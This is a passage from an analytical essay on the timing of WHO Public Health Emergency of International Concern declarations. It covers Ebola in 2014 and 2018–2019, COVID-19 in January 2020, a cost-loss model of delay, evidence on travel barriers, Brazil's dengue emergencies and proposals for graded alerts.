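By May 2015 the epidemic had killed more than 11,000 people, over nine-tenths of them after the declaration. Jha said the delay did "enormous" harm, according to The Week's *Ebola crisis*. Matthieu Kamwa, a former WHO doctor who had worked on an Ebola outbreak in the DRC, said an earlier alarm would have saved lives, though neither remark is a numerical estimate.

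Reported cases quadrupled between early June and early August, from about 425 to 1,711. If the epidemic grew steadily, the same response starting two months sooner would have faced about a quarter as many patients. The early counts were unreliable, so this estimate is rough, but the advantage would still have been large.

But the calculation estimates the effect of an earlier response, and a declaration does not guarantee one. More sophisticated epidemic models have the same limitation. They can estimate how many infections earlier treatment beds would have prevented, but the modeller has to choose the date the beds arrive. Whether a PHEIC in June would have brought them sooner depends on what governments would have done.

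Large-scale help took weeks to arrive even after the August declaration. The United States deployed about 3,000 military personnel to Liberia only in September, when the UN Security Council called the outbreak a threat to international peace and security and the UN created a special Ebola mission (Calain and Abu Sa'Da, 2015). US marines were still arriving near Monrovia, the Liberian capital, on 9 October, two months after the declaration. Britain and France pledged clinics, China sent a laboratory team of 59, and Cuba sent more than 400 health workers.

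Calain and Abu Sa'Da, who worked for an MSF research unit, argue that governments acted when they realised that Ebola could easily spread out of Africa. On this view, the traveller who flew to Nigeria may have prompted both the declaration and the foreign aid, and a PHEIC in June might have brought little help. Aylward similarly said that people responded to the declaration by trying to restrict travel, when he would have expected them to send staff and money. The WHO also had no money of its own to release. The review after the 2009 pandemic had suggested a $100 million emergency fund, but nobody had created it.

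On the other side, Joanne Liu, MSF's international president, argued that a declaration is a signal nobody can ignore. She had urged Chan on 30 July to make one. The Interim Assessment Panel also found that the WHO had activated many of its procedures late because of its judgements about whether to declare a PHEIC. This is strong evidence against the agency's claim that its response did not depend on the declaration. The August recommendations could also have come sooner. In them, Chan asked the presidents of the affected countries to declare national emergencies, release emergency funds, pay health workers on time and screen departing travellers for fever.

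An earlier declaration would therefore probably have saved some lives, but far fewer than a prompt response would have. The US CDC activated its emergency centre on 9 July, a month before the PHEIC, and the WHO did not need a declaration to send Ndihokubwayo the experienced responders he had asked for in April.

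## Why was no emergency declared on 23 January 2020, and did the week's delay matter?

The WHO did not declare COVID-19 a PHEIC on 23 January 2020 because its Emergency Committee was almost evenly divided and Tedros sided with the members who wanted to wait. He declared one on 30 January, after the virus had begun to spread between people outside China. The outbreak had probably met the definition of a PHEIC a week earlier. But the week's delay seems to have mattered much less than governments' slow response to the declaration, since most did little until March.

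### What the committee knew

The committee had 15 members from 13 countries, including China (Jee, 2020, *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*). Youngmee Jee, an infectious disease expert at Seoul National University, was a member. Didier Houssin, a former head of France's health directorate, chaired the meetings.

The table draws mainly on the committee's statements and a press briefing. The statements are in WHO (2020) and WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020), and the briefing is in Rev's *World Health Organization Coronavirus Update Transcript* (2020). The American case comes from Scientific American.

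| | 22 January | 23 January | 30 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases in China | 291 in the data China presented | 557 | 7,711 |
| Deaths in China | – | 17 | 170 |
| Cases elsewhere | A few, in Japan, South Korea, Thailand and the United States | The same countries, and a possible case in Singapore | 83 in 18 countries |
| Spread between people in China | Among close contacts and in hospitals | Long chains of infection in Wuhan, shorter ones elsewhere | Continuing in and beyond Wuhan |
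| Spread between people elsewhere | None known | None known | In three countries |
| Committee's view | Evenly split | Still split | Almost unanimous for a PHEIC |

By 22 January nobody disputed that the virus could pass between people, since Chinese experts had confirmed it on national television two days earlier. The committee wanted to know how easily it spread and how dangerous it was. The Chinese data were a poor guide to either, because they included patients who had needed hospital care and probably missed many milder infections, so nobody could tell what share of infected people would die.

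Michael Ryan, the WHO's emergencies chief, described another gap. China was reporting cases by the date officials confirmed them, which might be weeks after the patients fell ill. A jump in the daily total could mean that the virus was spreading faster, or only that doctors were looking harder. The WHO could have worked out how quickly the outbreak was doubling if it had known when each patient fell ill. Ryan told reporters he looked forward to receiving such data "as soon as possible".

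Villarreal (2022), in *Pandemics, Expertise and Deliberation at the International Level*, complains that the WHO did not clearly indicate what information was missing. That is a fair criticism of the written statement, but at the briefing Ryan and his colleagues had explained much of what was missing.

The committee was due to stop there, but on 22 January Wuhan's authorities announced that they would close the city's transport links. Tedros asked the committee to meet again the next day to consider this and any new data. Chinese officials then reported fourth-generation cases in Wuhan, meaning patients several links down a chain of infection. The day before, WHO staff had said they had seen no evidence of such chains. The committee also heard a preliminary estimate that R0 was between 1.4 and 2.5, high enough for the outbreak to keep growing unless something slowed it.

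The new information answered some of the committee's questions about spread, and all of it suggested a larger outbreak. The committee did not change its advice, so missing data cannot fully explain the decision to wait.

### Why half the members wanted to wait

Houssin said on 22 January that the committee had split "50, 50, even", but Villarreal reports a slight majority against declaring. Members who favoured a PHEIC pointed to the rising number of cases and the way the outbreak was developing, according to Down To Earth's *Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet* (2020). The others thought it was too early because there were few cases outside China and the Chinese authorities were making the right efforts. Several also disliked having to choose between a full PHEIC and nothing.

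The small number of foreign cases was a weak reason to wait. A PHEIC requires only a risk to other states, and the committee warned that "further international exportation of cases may appear in any country". According to Devex, Tedros said on 23 January that the outbreak was an emergency in China but "has not yet become a global health emergency", though it might become one. The PHEIC definition was written to cover an outbreak in one country that may become a global emergency.

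China's efforts were also a poor reason to delay. Half the committee found them reassuring. The lockdown of Wuhan might contain the virus, but it was also evidence of how bad the outbreak was, since a government does not seal off a city of ten million people for a minor local problem.

Severity was a better reason for doubt. Houssin noted that the new virus appeared to kill a much smaller share of patients than SARS or MERS had, and said the committee needed to know more to decide whether it was a major threat. A new virus that caused only colds would hardly justify a PHEIC. But China had reported that a quarter of confirmed patients were severely ill, and a virus with a fairly low death rate can still kill a great many people if it spreads widely.

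The people involved also seem to have been unsure which test they were applying. When a reporter asked what turned a local emergency into an international one, Ryan listed conditions that resembled the Annex 2 questions for notification. A journalist from Science pointed out that the outbreak seemed to have met them all. Jee's article likewise gives the Annex 2 questions as the test for a PHEIC. Using those questions by mistake should have made a declaration more likely, because they are easy to satisfy. The members who wanted to wait until the virus was spreading in other countries were in effect applying a stricter test than either text contains.

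Some people also misunderstood who had to agree. Jee wrote that the WHO did not declare a PHEIC because the committee had not reached the required consensus. Houssin told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the Director-General could not declare an emergency alone and had to base the decision on the committee's advice. But the committee only advises, so Tedros could have declared a PHEIC on 23 January with the support of about half its members, as he later did for mpox with fewer than half. However, no Director-General had ever gone against a committee, and this committee had offered to meet again within about ten days.

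### What had changed by 30 January

China's confirmed cases rose almost fourteenfold during the week's delay, though some of the increase came from patients who had fallen ill earlier. China also had 12,167 suspected cases. Of the 83 patients in other countries, seven had not been to China. The committee knew of person-to-person spread in three countries outside China, and that evening Tedros named four: Germany, Japan, Vietnam and the United States.

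This foreign spread persuaded most of those who had hesitated. Jee recalled that the committee reached agreement after watching community transmission develop abroad. At the press conference (Rev, *Transcript*, 2020), Tedros said the main reason for the declaration was what was happening in other countries, rather than in China. He was most worried about countries with weak health systems.

Houssin's other reason was that some governments had taken "questionable measures" against travellers, and a PHEIC would help the WHO ask them for their evidence and press them to reconsider. In 2014, WHO officials had feared that declaring an Ebola emergency would provoke travel restrictions. This time governments had imposed restrictions before any declaration, so withholding one could no longer prevent them.

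### Was the WHO under pressure from China?

The best evidence of how the WHO dealt with China comes from recordings of internal WHO meetings, which the Associated Press obtained and reported on in June 2020. The Los Angeles Times' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020) recounts that one government laboratory had decoded the virus's genome by 2 January, and two more had by 5 January. The government laboratories released their sequences only after Zhang Yongzhen, a scientist in Shanghai, published his on 11 January. China then held back detailed patient data for at least two more weeks.

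Gauden Galea, the WHO's top official in China, complained at one meeting that China was giving the agency information "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. Ryan wanted to press China harder and feared that people would blame the WHO if things went wrong. In public, the WHO praised China. Tedros told reporters on 22 January that China had shared the genome "immediately", although it was published more than a week after it was first sequenced.

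The Associated Press concluded that China had kept the WHO largely uninformed, and that the WHO had probably praised China to coax it into sharing more information. The recordings are strong evidence of frustration, because the officials were speaking privately, before they had a record to defend. They are weaker evidence of the whole story, because outsiders have seen only the quotations that journalists chose. To protect its sources, the Associated Press would not release the audio or transcripts, and the WHO officials it named declined to answer its questions without them.

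A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the report "totally untrue", according to KFF's *Reuters* (2020). His denial is unconvincing, at least about the genome. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review that the World Health Assembly requested, also dates the first near-complete sequence to 2 January and the first publication to 11 January. Ryan's public request for data on 22 January is also consistent with the recordings.

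But the recordings do not show that China asked the WHO to delay a declaration. That claim comes from the German magazine Der Spiegel, which reported in May 2020 that, according to German intelligence, President Xi Jinping had asked Tedros on 21 January to withhold news of human-to-human spread and delay a global warning. The WHO denied this and said the two men had not spoken that day. This anonymous account of an intelligence finding is much weaker evidence than a recording, and part of it makes little sense, because Chinese experts had announced human-to-human spread on television on 20 January.

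Some Chinese influence was legal. Article 12 obliges the Director-General to consult the affected state, and Chinese officials briefed the committee at its meetings. Other governments may also have had influence. Pielke's *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice* cites a suggestion by Clare Wenham and colleagues that representatives of member states may have pushed against a PHEIC, and reports that national governments employed at least half of the 19 people then on the WHO's list of committee members. This justifies suspicion but little more, because many leading outbreak experts work for governments and the WHO has not published who took which side.

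Villarreal offers a more likely explanation, that the WHO was deferential because it needed data it had no power to demand. The Independent Oversight and Advisory Committee, which monitors the WHO's emergency work, also noted that the WHO cannot punish a state for breaking the IHR (IOAC).

The Chinese government's failure to supply complete data gave cautious committee members a respectable reason to wait, so it benefited from a delay it did not need to ask for. The government may also have known more than the committee did. Kang (2021), in *China Confronts COVID-19*, a collection of Associated Press reports, says top Chinese officials had secretly concluded in mid-January that they were probably facing a pandemic.

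### Did the week matter?

The Independent Panel, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January. Its argument is thin, because the report lists the Annex 2 questions for notification instead of going through the three criteria for a PHEIC. But the conclusion holds under those criteria. The virus was new and had led China to close off a major city, travellers had carried it abroad, and the committee was already advising other countries to prepare.

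The Associated Press cited Chinese data, compiled later, suggesting that the outbreak grew 100- to 200-fold between 2 and 30 January. At a steady rate, it would have grown three- to fourfold each week. A government that acted a week sooner might therefore have had a third or a quarter as many infections to deal with.

Only governments that would have acted on a declaration could have had that advantage, and there were few of them. On 30 January the committee said it was still possible to stop the virus if countries found and isolated patients early, traced their contacts and kept people apart. On 4 February, Tedros told member states that there were 176 cases in 24 countries outside China, few enough that health officials could still have hoped to trace them. The Independent Panel, which called February 2020 "a lost month", found that only a minority of countries took comprehensive measures.

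The Panel said governments did not act because they did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting seemed to have fewer drawbacks than acting while the danger was uncertain. A declaration eight days earlier would not necessarily have changed either of these. According to Medical Xpress (2021), the Panel acknowledged that the outcome might have been the same even with an earlier declaration, given how little countries did.

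Some governments acted before the WHO declared an emergency. Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced by 1 January that they would screen travellers, according to the Panel's companion report, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021). China closed off Wuhan a week before the declaration. The governments most likely to act had already begun, and many of the others ignored the declaration. Poorer countries that depended on the WHO's help probably had the most to gain from an earlier one. The WHO published its response plan four days after the declaration and held a research meeting about a week later, and both might have come sooner if it had declared the emergency on 23 January.

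The WHO also weakened its message. On 30 January Tedros said he believed China would bring the outbreak under control, and stressed the danger to countries with weaker health systems. A health minister in a rich country could easily have concluded that the emergency did not concern their country. Yet Lombardy, in northern Italy, and New York were among the places the virus hit hardest over the next two months.

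The WHO advised against restricting travel when it declared the PHEIC, so an earlier declaration would probably also have brought that advice earlier. Villarreal points out that the WHO cited no scientific evidence for it. Many governments disregarded the advice, and the WHO had softened its wording by the end of April. Later research suggested that travel restrictions had some effect, although this was hard to separate from the effect of other measures. If restrictions did slow the virus, any government that followed the advice would have been worse off for receiving it sooner.

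Earlier delays may have done more harm. The committee first met 22 days after the WHO learned of the outbreak, and for most of that time the agency told countries that there was no definitive evidence of spread between people. The Independent Panel thought the WHO should have advised them to assume such spread until the evidence showed otherwise, because viruses of this kind usually pass between people. The WHO could have issued that warning without declaring a PHEIC. Had it done so in early January, when people were still travelling freely from Wuhan, doctors elsewhere might have started looking for infections that they later missed.

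The Panel also found that China could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January, according to UN News' *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response* (2021). China protested that this was unfair because its officials were still trying to understand the disease at the time. The objection has some merit for the first days of January, but less if Kang is right about what China's leaders had concluded by the middle of the month.

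### The announcement of 11 March

As the virus spread in February, people increasingly urged the WHO to call the outbreak a pandemic. Tedros did so on 11 March, when there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries. The WHO said it was alarmed by the spread and by how little governments were doing about it.

Sources disagree about whether Tedros declared a pandemic or only described the outbreak as one. Jee writes that he "declared" a pandemic, but adds that the WHO had no exact criteria for doing so and had previously declared only influenza pandemics. The Independent Panel writes that the WHO "characterized" the outbreak as a pandemic, and notes that the IHR neither used nor defined the word. The Panel's wording is more accurate. The WHO's influenza guidance provided for a pandemic declaration, but COVID-19 is not influenza, and the only formal alarm Tedros could raise under the IHR was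 a PHEIC, which he had already declared. He needed no special power to describe the outbreak as a pandemic, and his description created no new legal duties.

The WHO's announcement in March that COVID-19 was a pandemic nevertheless seems to have had more effect than the PHEIC. The Independent Panel found that a strikingly large number of countries took concerted action only in March, after the announcement. Jee, writing that month, had expected it to make little difference to what governments did.

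The timing does not prove that the word "pandemic" made governments act. The term is easier to understand than "Public Health Emergency of International Concern", and many people may have taken it for a higher level of alert. But by March many governments had widespread infections at home, alarming reports from abroad and hospitals filling with patients. They might have acted at about the same time whatever Tedros had called the outbreak. Separating the two effects would require comparing countries that had few cases on 11 March with similar countries where the virus was already widespread, which the Panel did not do.

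## When is it right to wait, and how do political costs make officials wait too long?

It is right to wait before declaring an emergency if officials will soon learn more, and if they expect the delay to do less harm than a false alarm would. Officials who fear blame for a false alarm will wait longer than they should. It is hard to tell whether officials are waiting to avoid blame or to avoid harm, because a declaration can do damage. Many governments have responded to a PHEIC by restricting travel from the affected countries. Fear of such restrictions was one reason the WHO decided three times not to declare an emergency over Ebola in the eastern DRC in 2018 and 2019.

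### The arithmetic of waiting

Meteorologists use a rule called the cost-loss model to decide when a forecast justifies precautions, such as heating an orchard against frost. J. C. Thompson and Glenn Brier described it in *The Economic Utility of Weather Forecasts* (1955). If precautions cost C and prevent a loss of L when frost comes, they are worth taking when the probability of frost is above C/L.

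The same reasoning applies to emergencies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a declaration does 10 units of harm through lost trade and diverted staff, and averts 200 units of harm if the threat is real. If p is the probability that the threat is real, declaring prevents a net 200p − 10 units of harm on average, so it is better than doing nothing if p > 5%.

Officials can also wait for better evidence. Suppose a week's wait would settle whether the threat is real, but would leave only 140 units of harm to avert. If the threat turns out to be real, the officials declare an emergency, which costs 10 and averts 140, for a gain of 130. If it does not, they do nothing and lose nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 130p on average, and declaring now is better only if:

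200p − 10 > 130p

70p > 10

p > 1/7, or about 14%

Between 5% and 14%, declaring now would do more good than harm, but waiting a week would do even better.

Now suppose the official who decides also suffers a personal cost of 10 for a false alarm, perhaps because angry governments make the job harder. The probability of a false alarm is 1 − p, so for this official declaring now is worth 200p − 10 − 10(1 − p), or 210p − 20. Waiting is still worth 130p, because an official who waits for the answer never raises a false alarm. Declaring now is better for the official only if:

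210p − 20 > 130p

80p > 20

p > 25%

| Probability that the threat is real | Value to the public of declaring now | Value to the official of declaring now | Value to either of waiting a week | Best for the public | Best for the official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −4 | −13.7 | 3.9 | Wait | Wait |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 13 | Wait | Wait |
| 20% | 30 | 22 | 26 | Declare | Wait |
| 30% | 50 | 43 | 39 | Declare | Declare |

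Waiting is therefore sometimes rational even for an official with no personal stake. When p is between 14% and 25%, a personal stake makes the official wait even though the public would be better off with a declaration.

People also blame officials for declaring too late, which encourages officials to declare sooner, but this penalty has to be much larger than the one for a false alarm to have as much effect. When p is 1 in 7, a false alarm is six times as likely as a real emergency, so the official would have to expect a personal penalty of 60 for declaring late to cancel out the penalty of 10 for a false alarm.

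Waiting is also worth less if it may not bring an answer. Suppose the week has only an even chance of settling the question, and the officials will declare anyway if it doesn't. The threshold for declaring immediately then falls from 1 in 7 to 1 in 13, or about 8%. Officials who want to wait should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn and by when. The WHO officials who advised against an Ebola declaration in June 2014 were mostly worried about how governments would react, and they would not have learned much about that from another week of case reports.

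No real committee could measure deaths, trade and reputations precisely on one scale, or know p for a new virus. But the model does show why motives are hard to judge from outside. If declaring did 20 units of harm instead of 10, an official with no personal stake would also have a threshold of 25%. Someone who saw only the delay could not tell whether the official was protecting a career or the country with the outbreak, so it matters how much damage declarations really do.

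### Do declarations provoke travel and trade barriers?

After declaring H1N1 a PHEIC in 2009, the WHO advised against restricting trade or travel. The political scientist Catherine Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, found that 47 of the WHO's 193 member states imposed restrictions anyway. Democracies with weak health systems were the most likely to impose them, and the quickest. Worsnop argues that restrictions give political cover to elected leaders who know their hospitals could not cope with an outbreak, because voters see them doing something even if it doesn't keep the virus out.

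She cites an estimate that Mexico lost $2.3 billion in trade in the spring of 2009. Barriers were probably not the only cause, since Mexico had also closed much of its own economy for several days and the world was in recession. But the figure gives an idea of what a government may think it risks by reporting an outbreak.

Two studies counted the barriers during the West African Ebola outbreak, when the WHO again advised against general travel bans. *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2016) found usable information for 187 states, using government, travel and news websites searched in March and April 2015 and enquiries to embassies where these were unclear. Of those states, 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola, and another 15 imposed other substantial restrictions, mostly quarantine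 or a medical certificate. Certificates based on a negative test made little medical sense. They could not show that a traveller was free of Ebola, because symptoms can take 21 days to appear and a test may miss the virus until the third day of illness.

In *Provoking Barriers*, Worsnop (2017) found barriers in fewer states, 44 of 194, but also recorded when each one acted. Only Gambia, in April, and Bahrain, on 4 August, acted before the declaration of 8 August 2014. The other 42 began on or after 9 August, and almost half of the 44 acted within about two weeks of the declaration. Controlling for the number of cases, she estimated that 1.29 more states per day imposed barriers in those two weeks than at other times, or about 18 more in all. The result also held when she controlled for media coverage, but the number of cases and deaths did not predict when states acted.

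This is fairly strong evidence that the declaration prompted some of the barriers, but it comes from one outbreak. The WHO declared the emergency shortly after a sick traveller had carried the virus to Nigeria by air, and that news could have alarmed governments by itself. Worsnop considered several such explanations, including that rich countries' fear had caused both the declaration and the barriers. African countries were especially likely to impose barriers in those two weeks and rich countries were not, which is evidence against that explanation. She did not establish how the declaration influenced governments, and acknowledged that other events could have a similar effect. A second wave of barriers began without a new declaration in the week of 12 October, just after the first person caught Ebola inside the United States.

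The second wave also weakens the case for withholding a declaration, because governments may impose barriers anyway once an outbreak becomes frightening enough. In 1965, long before PHEICs existed, 33 countries imposed excessive restrictions over cholera in Iran and nearby countries, according to Worsnop. In January 2020 some governments restricted travel before the WHO had declared an emergency, and every state took some border measure within the first few months of that year, according to *International border restrictions during COVID-19 as global health security theatre*. An official deciding whether to declare should count only the barriers that the declaration would add or bring forward.

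Private companies also cause some of the disruption. *Travel restrictions and infectious disease outbreaks* concludes that government decisions only partly explain why travel to West Africa stopped during the Ebola outbreak. According to Thomas Bollyky of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, all but two commercial airlines cancelled their flights, and insurers refused to cover rescue services in the area. The IHR give the WHO little influence over such companies.

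The WHO does have one way to deter governments from imposing barriers. Since 2005 it has had the authority to name states whose restrictions are excessive, but Worsnop found that it did not do so in 2009 or 2014. She thought this understandable, because the agency depends on those states for money and cooperation. But it meant that a government could ignore the WHO's advice without even being embarrassed.

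Travel restrictions returned with the Ebola emergency of 2026. In June the United States, which already restricted travel from the affected region, urged European governments to do the same before the football World Cup, according to The Straits Times' *US urges Ebola travel bans amid World Cup* (2026). Tedros, visiting Kampala on 8 June, called the restrictions on Uganda unnecessary and asked governments to reconsider them, as allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reports. He said that Uganda was reporting its cases openly and that the restrictions hurt its economy while doing little to stop the virus. Arab News' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) attributed the new measures to the WHO's declaration. That is plausible for the early measures, but by July, when the article appeared, governments also had a large and growing outbreak to react to.

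### Reporting and funding

Barriers do further harm if governments learn to hide outbreaks to avoid them. Every government would benefit if all of them reported outbreaks quickly and none imposed unnecessary barriers. But no government can credibly promise to keep its borders open when its voters are frightened, so a country that finds an outbreak has a reason to hide it. Worsnop cites Peru's cholera outbreak in 1991, India's plague outbreak in 1994 and China's concealment of SARS.

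A few famous cases can't show how often governments choose to delay reporting, because late reports may also come from countries with too few laboratories to notice an outbreak. *Concealing Disease* uses data on how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and finds that delays came from unwillingness to report as well as inability. This is better evidence than the individual cases, although researchers can only infer a government's unwillingness from its circumstances and behaviour. If the finding is right, more laboratories alone won't make reporting prompt.

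*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* notes that a report may also attract medical help, including vaccines. A government's choice therefore depends partly on whether it expects help to arrive before barriers do.

Governments would have less reason to fear declarations if they reliably brought in money, but the evidence that they do is much thinner than the evidence on trade and travel barriers. When the WHO declared the Ebola outbreak in the eastern DRC an emergency in July 2019, Fletcher (2019) wrote in *Ebola Emergency Shadowed By Cross-Border Risks, Funding Gaps & Vaccine Challenges* that the decision might increase aid but could also threaten trade and travel in the region. Gostin (2019), a global health lawyer at Georgetown University, called the declaration the clearest possible signal that the WHO needed more money and staff. Both wrote within a day of the declaration, so they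 were predicting its effect. Measuring that effect would require estimating what donors would have given anyway, which is difficult because the outbreaks that lead to declarations are also the most likely to attract donations.

A cautious official would therefore have fairly good evidence that a declaration would provoke barriers, but little evidence that it would raise money. The Emergency Committee reasoned in much this way about the outbreak in the eastern DRC.

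### Ebola in the eastern DRC, 2018–2019

The DRC notified WHO of this outbreak on 1 August 2018. The Emergency Committee advised against declaring a PHEIC in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, and Tedros accepted its advice each time.

The third refusal, made after the virus had reached Uganda, was the most controversial. According to *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, the committee called the outbreak extraordinary but did not think formal temporary recommendations would improve the response. The DRC was already sharing information and working with the WHO, so the committee expected a declaration to bring no benefit and to risk barriers that would hamper the responders. Gostin (2019) disagreed the same day, arguing that other countries lacked any sense of urgency and had left the work to the WHO's emergency staff and a few charities.

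On 17 July the committee met for the fourth time and advised declaring a PHEIC, and Tedros did so. *Why the DRC Ebola Outbreak Was Declared a Global Emergency* (MacIntyre and Aginam, 2019) reports that more than 2,000 people had fallen ill by then. The committee mainly cited the first case in Goma, a city of two million people on the border with Rwanda. It also wanted the world to "take notice and redouble our efforts".

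David Fidler, the international lawyer who had defended the WHO's caution in 2009, analysed the decisions the next day in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations. According to the Council's *Trade, Traffic, and the Future of the International Health Regulations*, he thought the episode had damaged the IHR more than earlier disputes. In 2014 critics had mostly blamed Chan for failing to use her power to declare an emergency. This time the WHO seemed to think that using the power would bring no epidemiological, political or legal benefit. The IHR also contain rules meant to limit trade and travel restrictions. Fidler argued that if officials withheld a declaration because they expected governments to impose such restrictions anyway, they had no confidence in those rules.

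Fidler thought the critics had done some damage too, because their sweeping attacks on the decisions as arbitrary, politicised and dismissive of international law made the whole procedure look illegitimate. He didn't think the July declaration repaired any of this damage. He found it hard to believe that a declaration that would have been useless and harmful in June had become useful a month later, and the WHO had made little effort to explain the change.

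The critics argued that the IHR provide no legal basis for refusing a declaration on the grounds that it would add nothing, since an event can require a coordinated response even when one is already under way. A WHO advisory group on infectious hazards defended the refusals in *The Lancet*. It argued that a committee acts consistently with the IHR when it tries to avoid provoking unnecessary restrictions on trade and travel, because preventing them is one of the IHR's main purposes.

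The critics had the better legal argument, at least about the committee. The treaty's purposes can help interpret an unclear criterion, but they don't add a fourth. Tedros had more discretion under Article 12. He could have said openly that the outbreak met the definition but that he thought a declaration unwise, though critics could have challenged that too.

The policy argument for refusing was stronger. The fear of trade and travel barriers was reasonable after 2014. Bollyky overstated how common they had been when he said at the same event that most other African nations had banned trade and travel from the worst-affected countries. Rhymer and Speare found entry bans in 18 of the 44 African states for which they had data. Fidler acknowledged that the response in the DRC was better than the one in West Africa, with a vaccine in use and organisations coordinating their work well before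 the declaration.

In the model's terms, the committee was saying that a declaration would avert very little. If declaring costs 10 and averts a loss of only 8, it is not worth doing even when the threat is certain. This is an argument against declaring at all, not for waiting for more evidence. If true, it would have justified the refusal in June, but the committee undermined it in July by saying that it wanted more attention for the outbreak. Gostin had complained about the lack of urgency in June, so a declaration could have drawn attention then.

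The best defence of the change is that there was now a case in Goma, a large border city with an international airport. An outbreak there could do far more harm than one in small towns, so a declaration might avert more. But according to Bollyky, many people had expected the virus to reach Goma after it crossed into Uganda. If the committee thought spread to Goma would make a declaration worthwhile, it had good reason to advise one while there was still time to prevent it.

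The WHO was still hesitant in July. Tedros and the committee's chair stressed that the outbreak was a regional problem, not a global threat, and spent as much time warning against restrictions as explaining why it was an emergency. Fidler was not sure whether the controversy had revealed deeper flaws in the IHR or was peculiar to this outbreak. He thought amending the treaty was politically impossible. The World Health Assembly amended it five years later, but the amendments do not settle whether a committee may consider the effects of a declaration.

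### Dengue emergencies in Brazil, 2024

The WHO has made too few declarations for a statistical study of what prompts them. Brazil offers more cases, because its states and cities can declare their own health emergencies. Local officials' incentives differ from the WHO's, because a declaration gives them access to additional and more flexible funding, and so a financial reason to declare early.

In 2024 Brazil had its largest recorded epidemic of dengue, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. *Early Warning Systems and Emergency Declarations During Brazil's Largest Dengue Outbreak* (Barberia, Boing and colleagues, 2026) calculated the weekly risk level in all 27 states (counting the Federal District) and their capitals. Four straight weeks of new cases above the upper limit of the usual range were enough for the "alert" level, and exponential growth in cases above that limit was enough for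 the "epidemic" level.

Twenty-four states reached the epidemic level, but only 11 declared an emergency. All 11 did so after reaching that level, 3 to 19 weeks after they first reached the alert level or higher. Seven capitals made their own declarations, also late. Bahia, one of the states with the heaviest burden of disease, never declared one.

The researchers then tested what distinguished the states that declared. Each additional consecutive week at the alert level raised the odds of a declaration by 23% for states and 47% for capitals. For a state with a 50% chance of declaring, one more week would raise that chance to about 55%. Neither the share of people enrolled in public primary care nor the political variables had a statistically significant effect.

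Politics may still matter alongside evidence. With only 27 states and 27 capitals, the study could have missed a large political effect, as Barberia and colleagues acknowledge. The estimated odds of declaring for governors allied with the president were about a third of those for other governors, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 4% of the other governors' odds to more than double them. The researchers suspect that governors opposed to the president avoided declarations that might make them look unable to cope. That may be true of some of them, but the estimate, though uncertain, suggests that allied governors were less likely to declare.

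The finding about weeks at the alert level also has limits. The researchers used each state's longest run of weeks at that level during the epidemic year, and do not seem to have excluded weeks after a declaration. Long epidemics may therefore have had more declarations because there was more time to make one. The researchers also classified the weeks using criteria that the health ministry published in 2025. Officials did not have these criteria during most of the epidemic, so a declaration that was late by this standard may not have looked late at the time.

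The delays are still surprising, because declarations bring money. Barberia and colleagues suggest that local officials may have thought their existing resources would be enough, or expected a higher level of government to step in. The law may also encourage delay, because local governments have to present evidence that an emergency could endanger public health and overwhelm local services. That evidence is easiest to find when hospitals are already filling up.

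## Would a graded alert work better than a yes-or-no declaration?

An alert below the PHEIC might have let the WHO warn governments sooner in 2014 and 2020, but most would probably have ignored it unless they had agreed in advance what to do. Experts and governments have debated such an alert since 2015. In 2024 member states decided against it and instead added a level above the PHEIC, called a pandemic emergency, which so far has few practical consequences.

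### Proposals for a lower alert

In July 2015, the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel suggested an intermediate alert. Its chair, Barbara Stocking, told CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, that a PHEIC was "very much a yes or no thing" and that by the time of a final decision, the world was too far into a crisis. Joanne Liu of MSF agreed, saying that without an earlier trigger, "we're always going to wait for the catastrophe to happen".

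David Fidler replied the same month, in *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015), that the WHO already had an intermediate step. The Director-General can convene an Emergency Committee, he wrote, and the meeting itself alerts the world that an outbreak is serious. By then the MERS committee had met nine times without the Director-General declaring a PHEIC. Fidler thought these meetings had kept the disease on the agenda and produced useful guidance. He also thought the panel should have asked why Chan did not convene a committee on Ebola sooner.

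WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2016) sets out a review committee's detailed version of the panel's suggestion, an "International Public Health Alert" for events that fell short of a PHEIC but still needed coordinated action. The WHO would consider the disease, its spread, how hard the response was to coordinate and whether the event might become a PHEIC. It would also consider political and media interest, an odd criterion for a system meant to draw attention to neglected outbreaks. A public manual would set out the criteria for the alert and the "operational and financial consequences" it would trigger. The review committee thought the WHO could do all this without amending the IHR.

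According to Zhang and Guo's *To tier or not to tier* (2025), the WHO's later strategic plans left out the alert. The idea returned in January 2020, when members of the COVID-19 committee complained that they had to choose between a PHEIC and nothing. Their chair, Didier Houssin, had also chaired the 2016 review.

Some governments then proposed a traffic-light system, with a lower level for less severe or regional events. The review committee on COVID-19 was sceptical. Its chair, Lothar Wieler, told member states in November 2020 that the relevance of an intermediate level needed to be examined, according to Devex's *How should the world be warned of global health emergencies*. In 2021 the committee concluded that a new level would not stop countries from ignoring the WHO's advice, as Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?* reports.

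### When would a lower alert help?

The invented numbers from the earlier example about waiting can also illustrate what a lower alert would add. A declaration does 10 units of harm. If the threat is real, declaring now averts 200 units, while waiting a week to find out for certain reduces that to 140.

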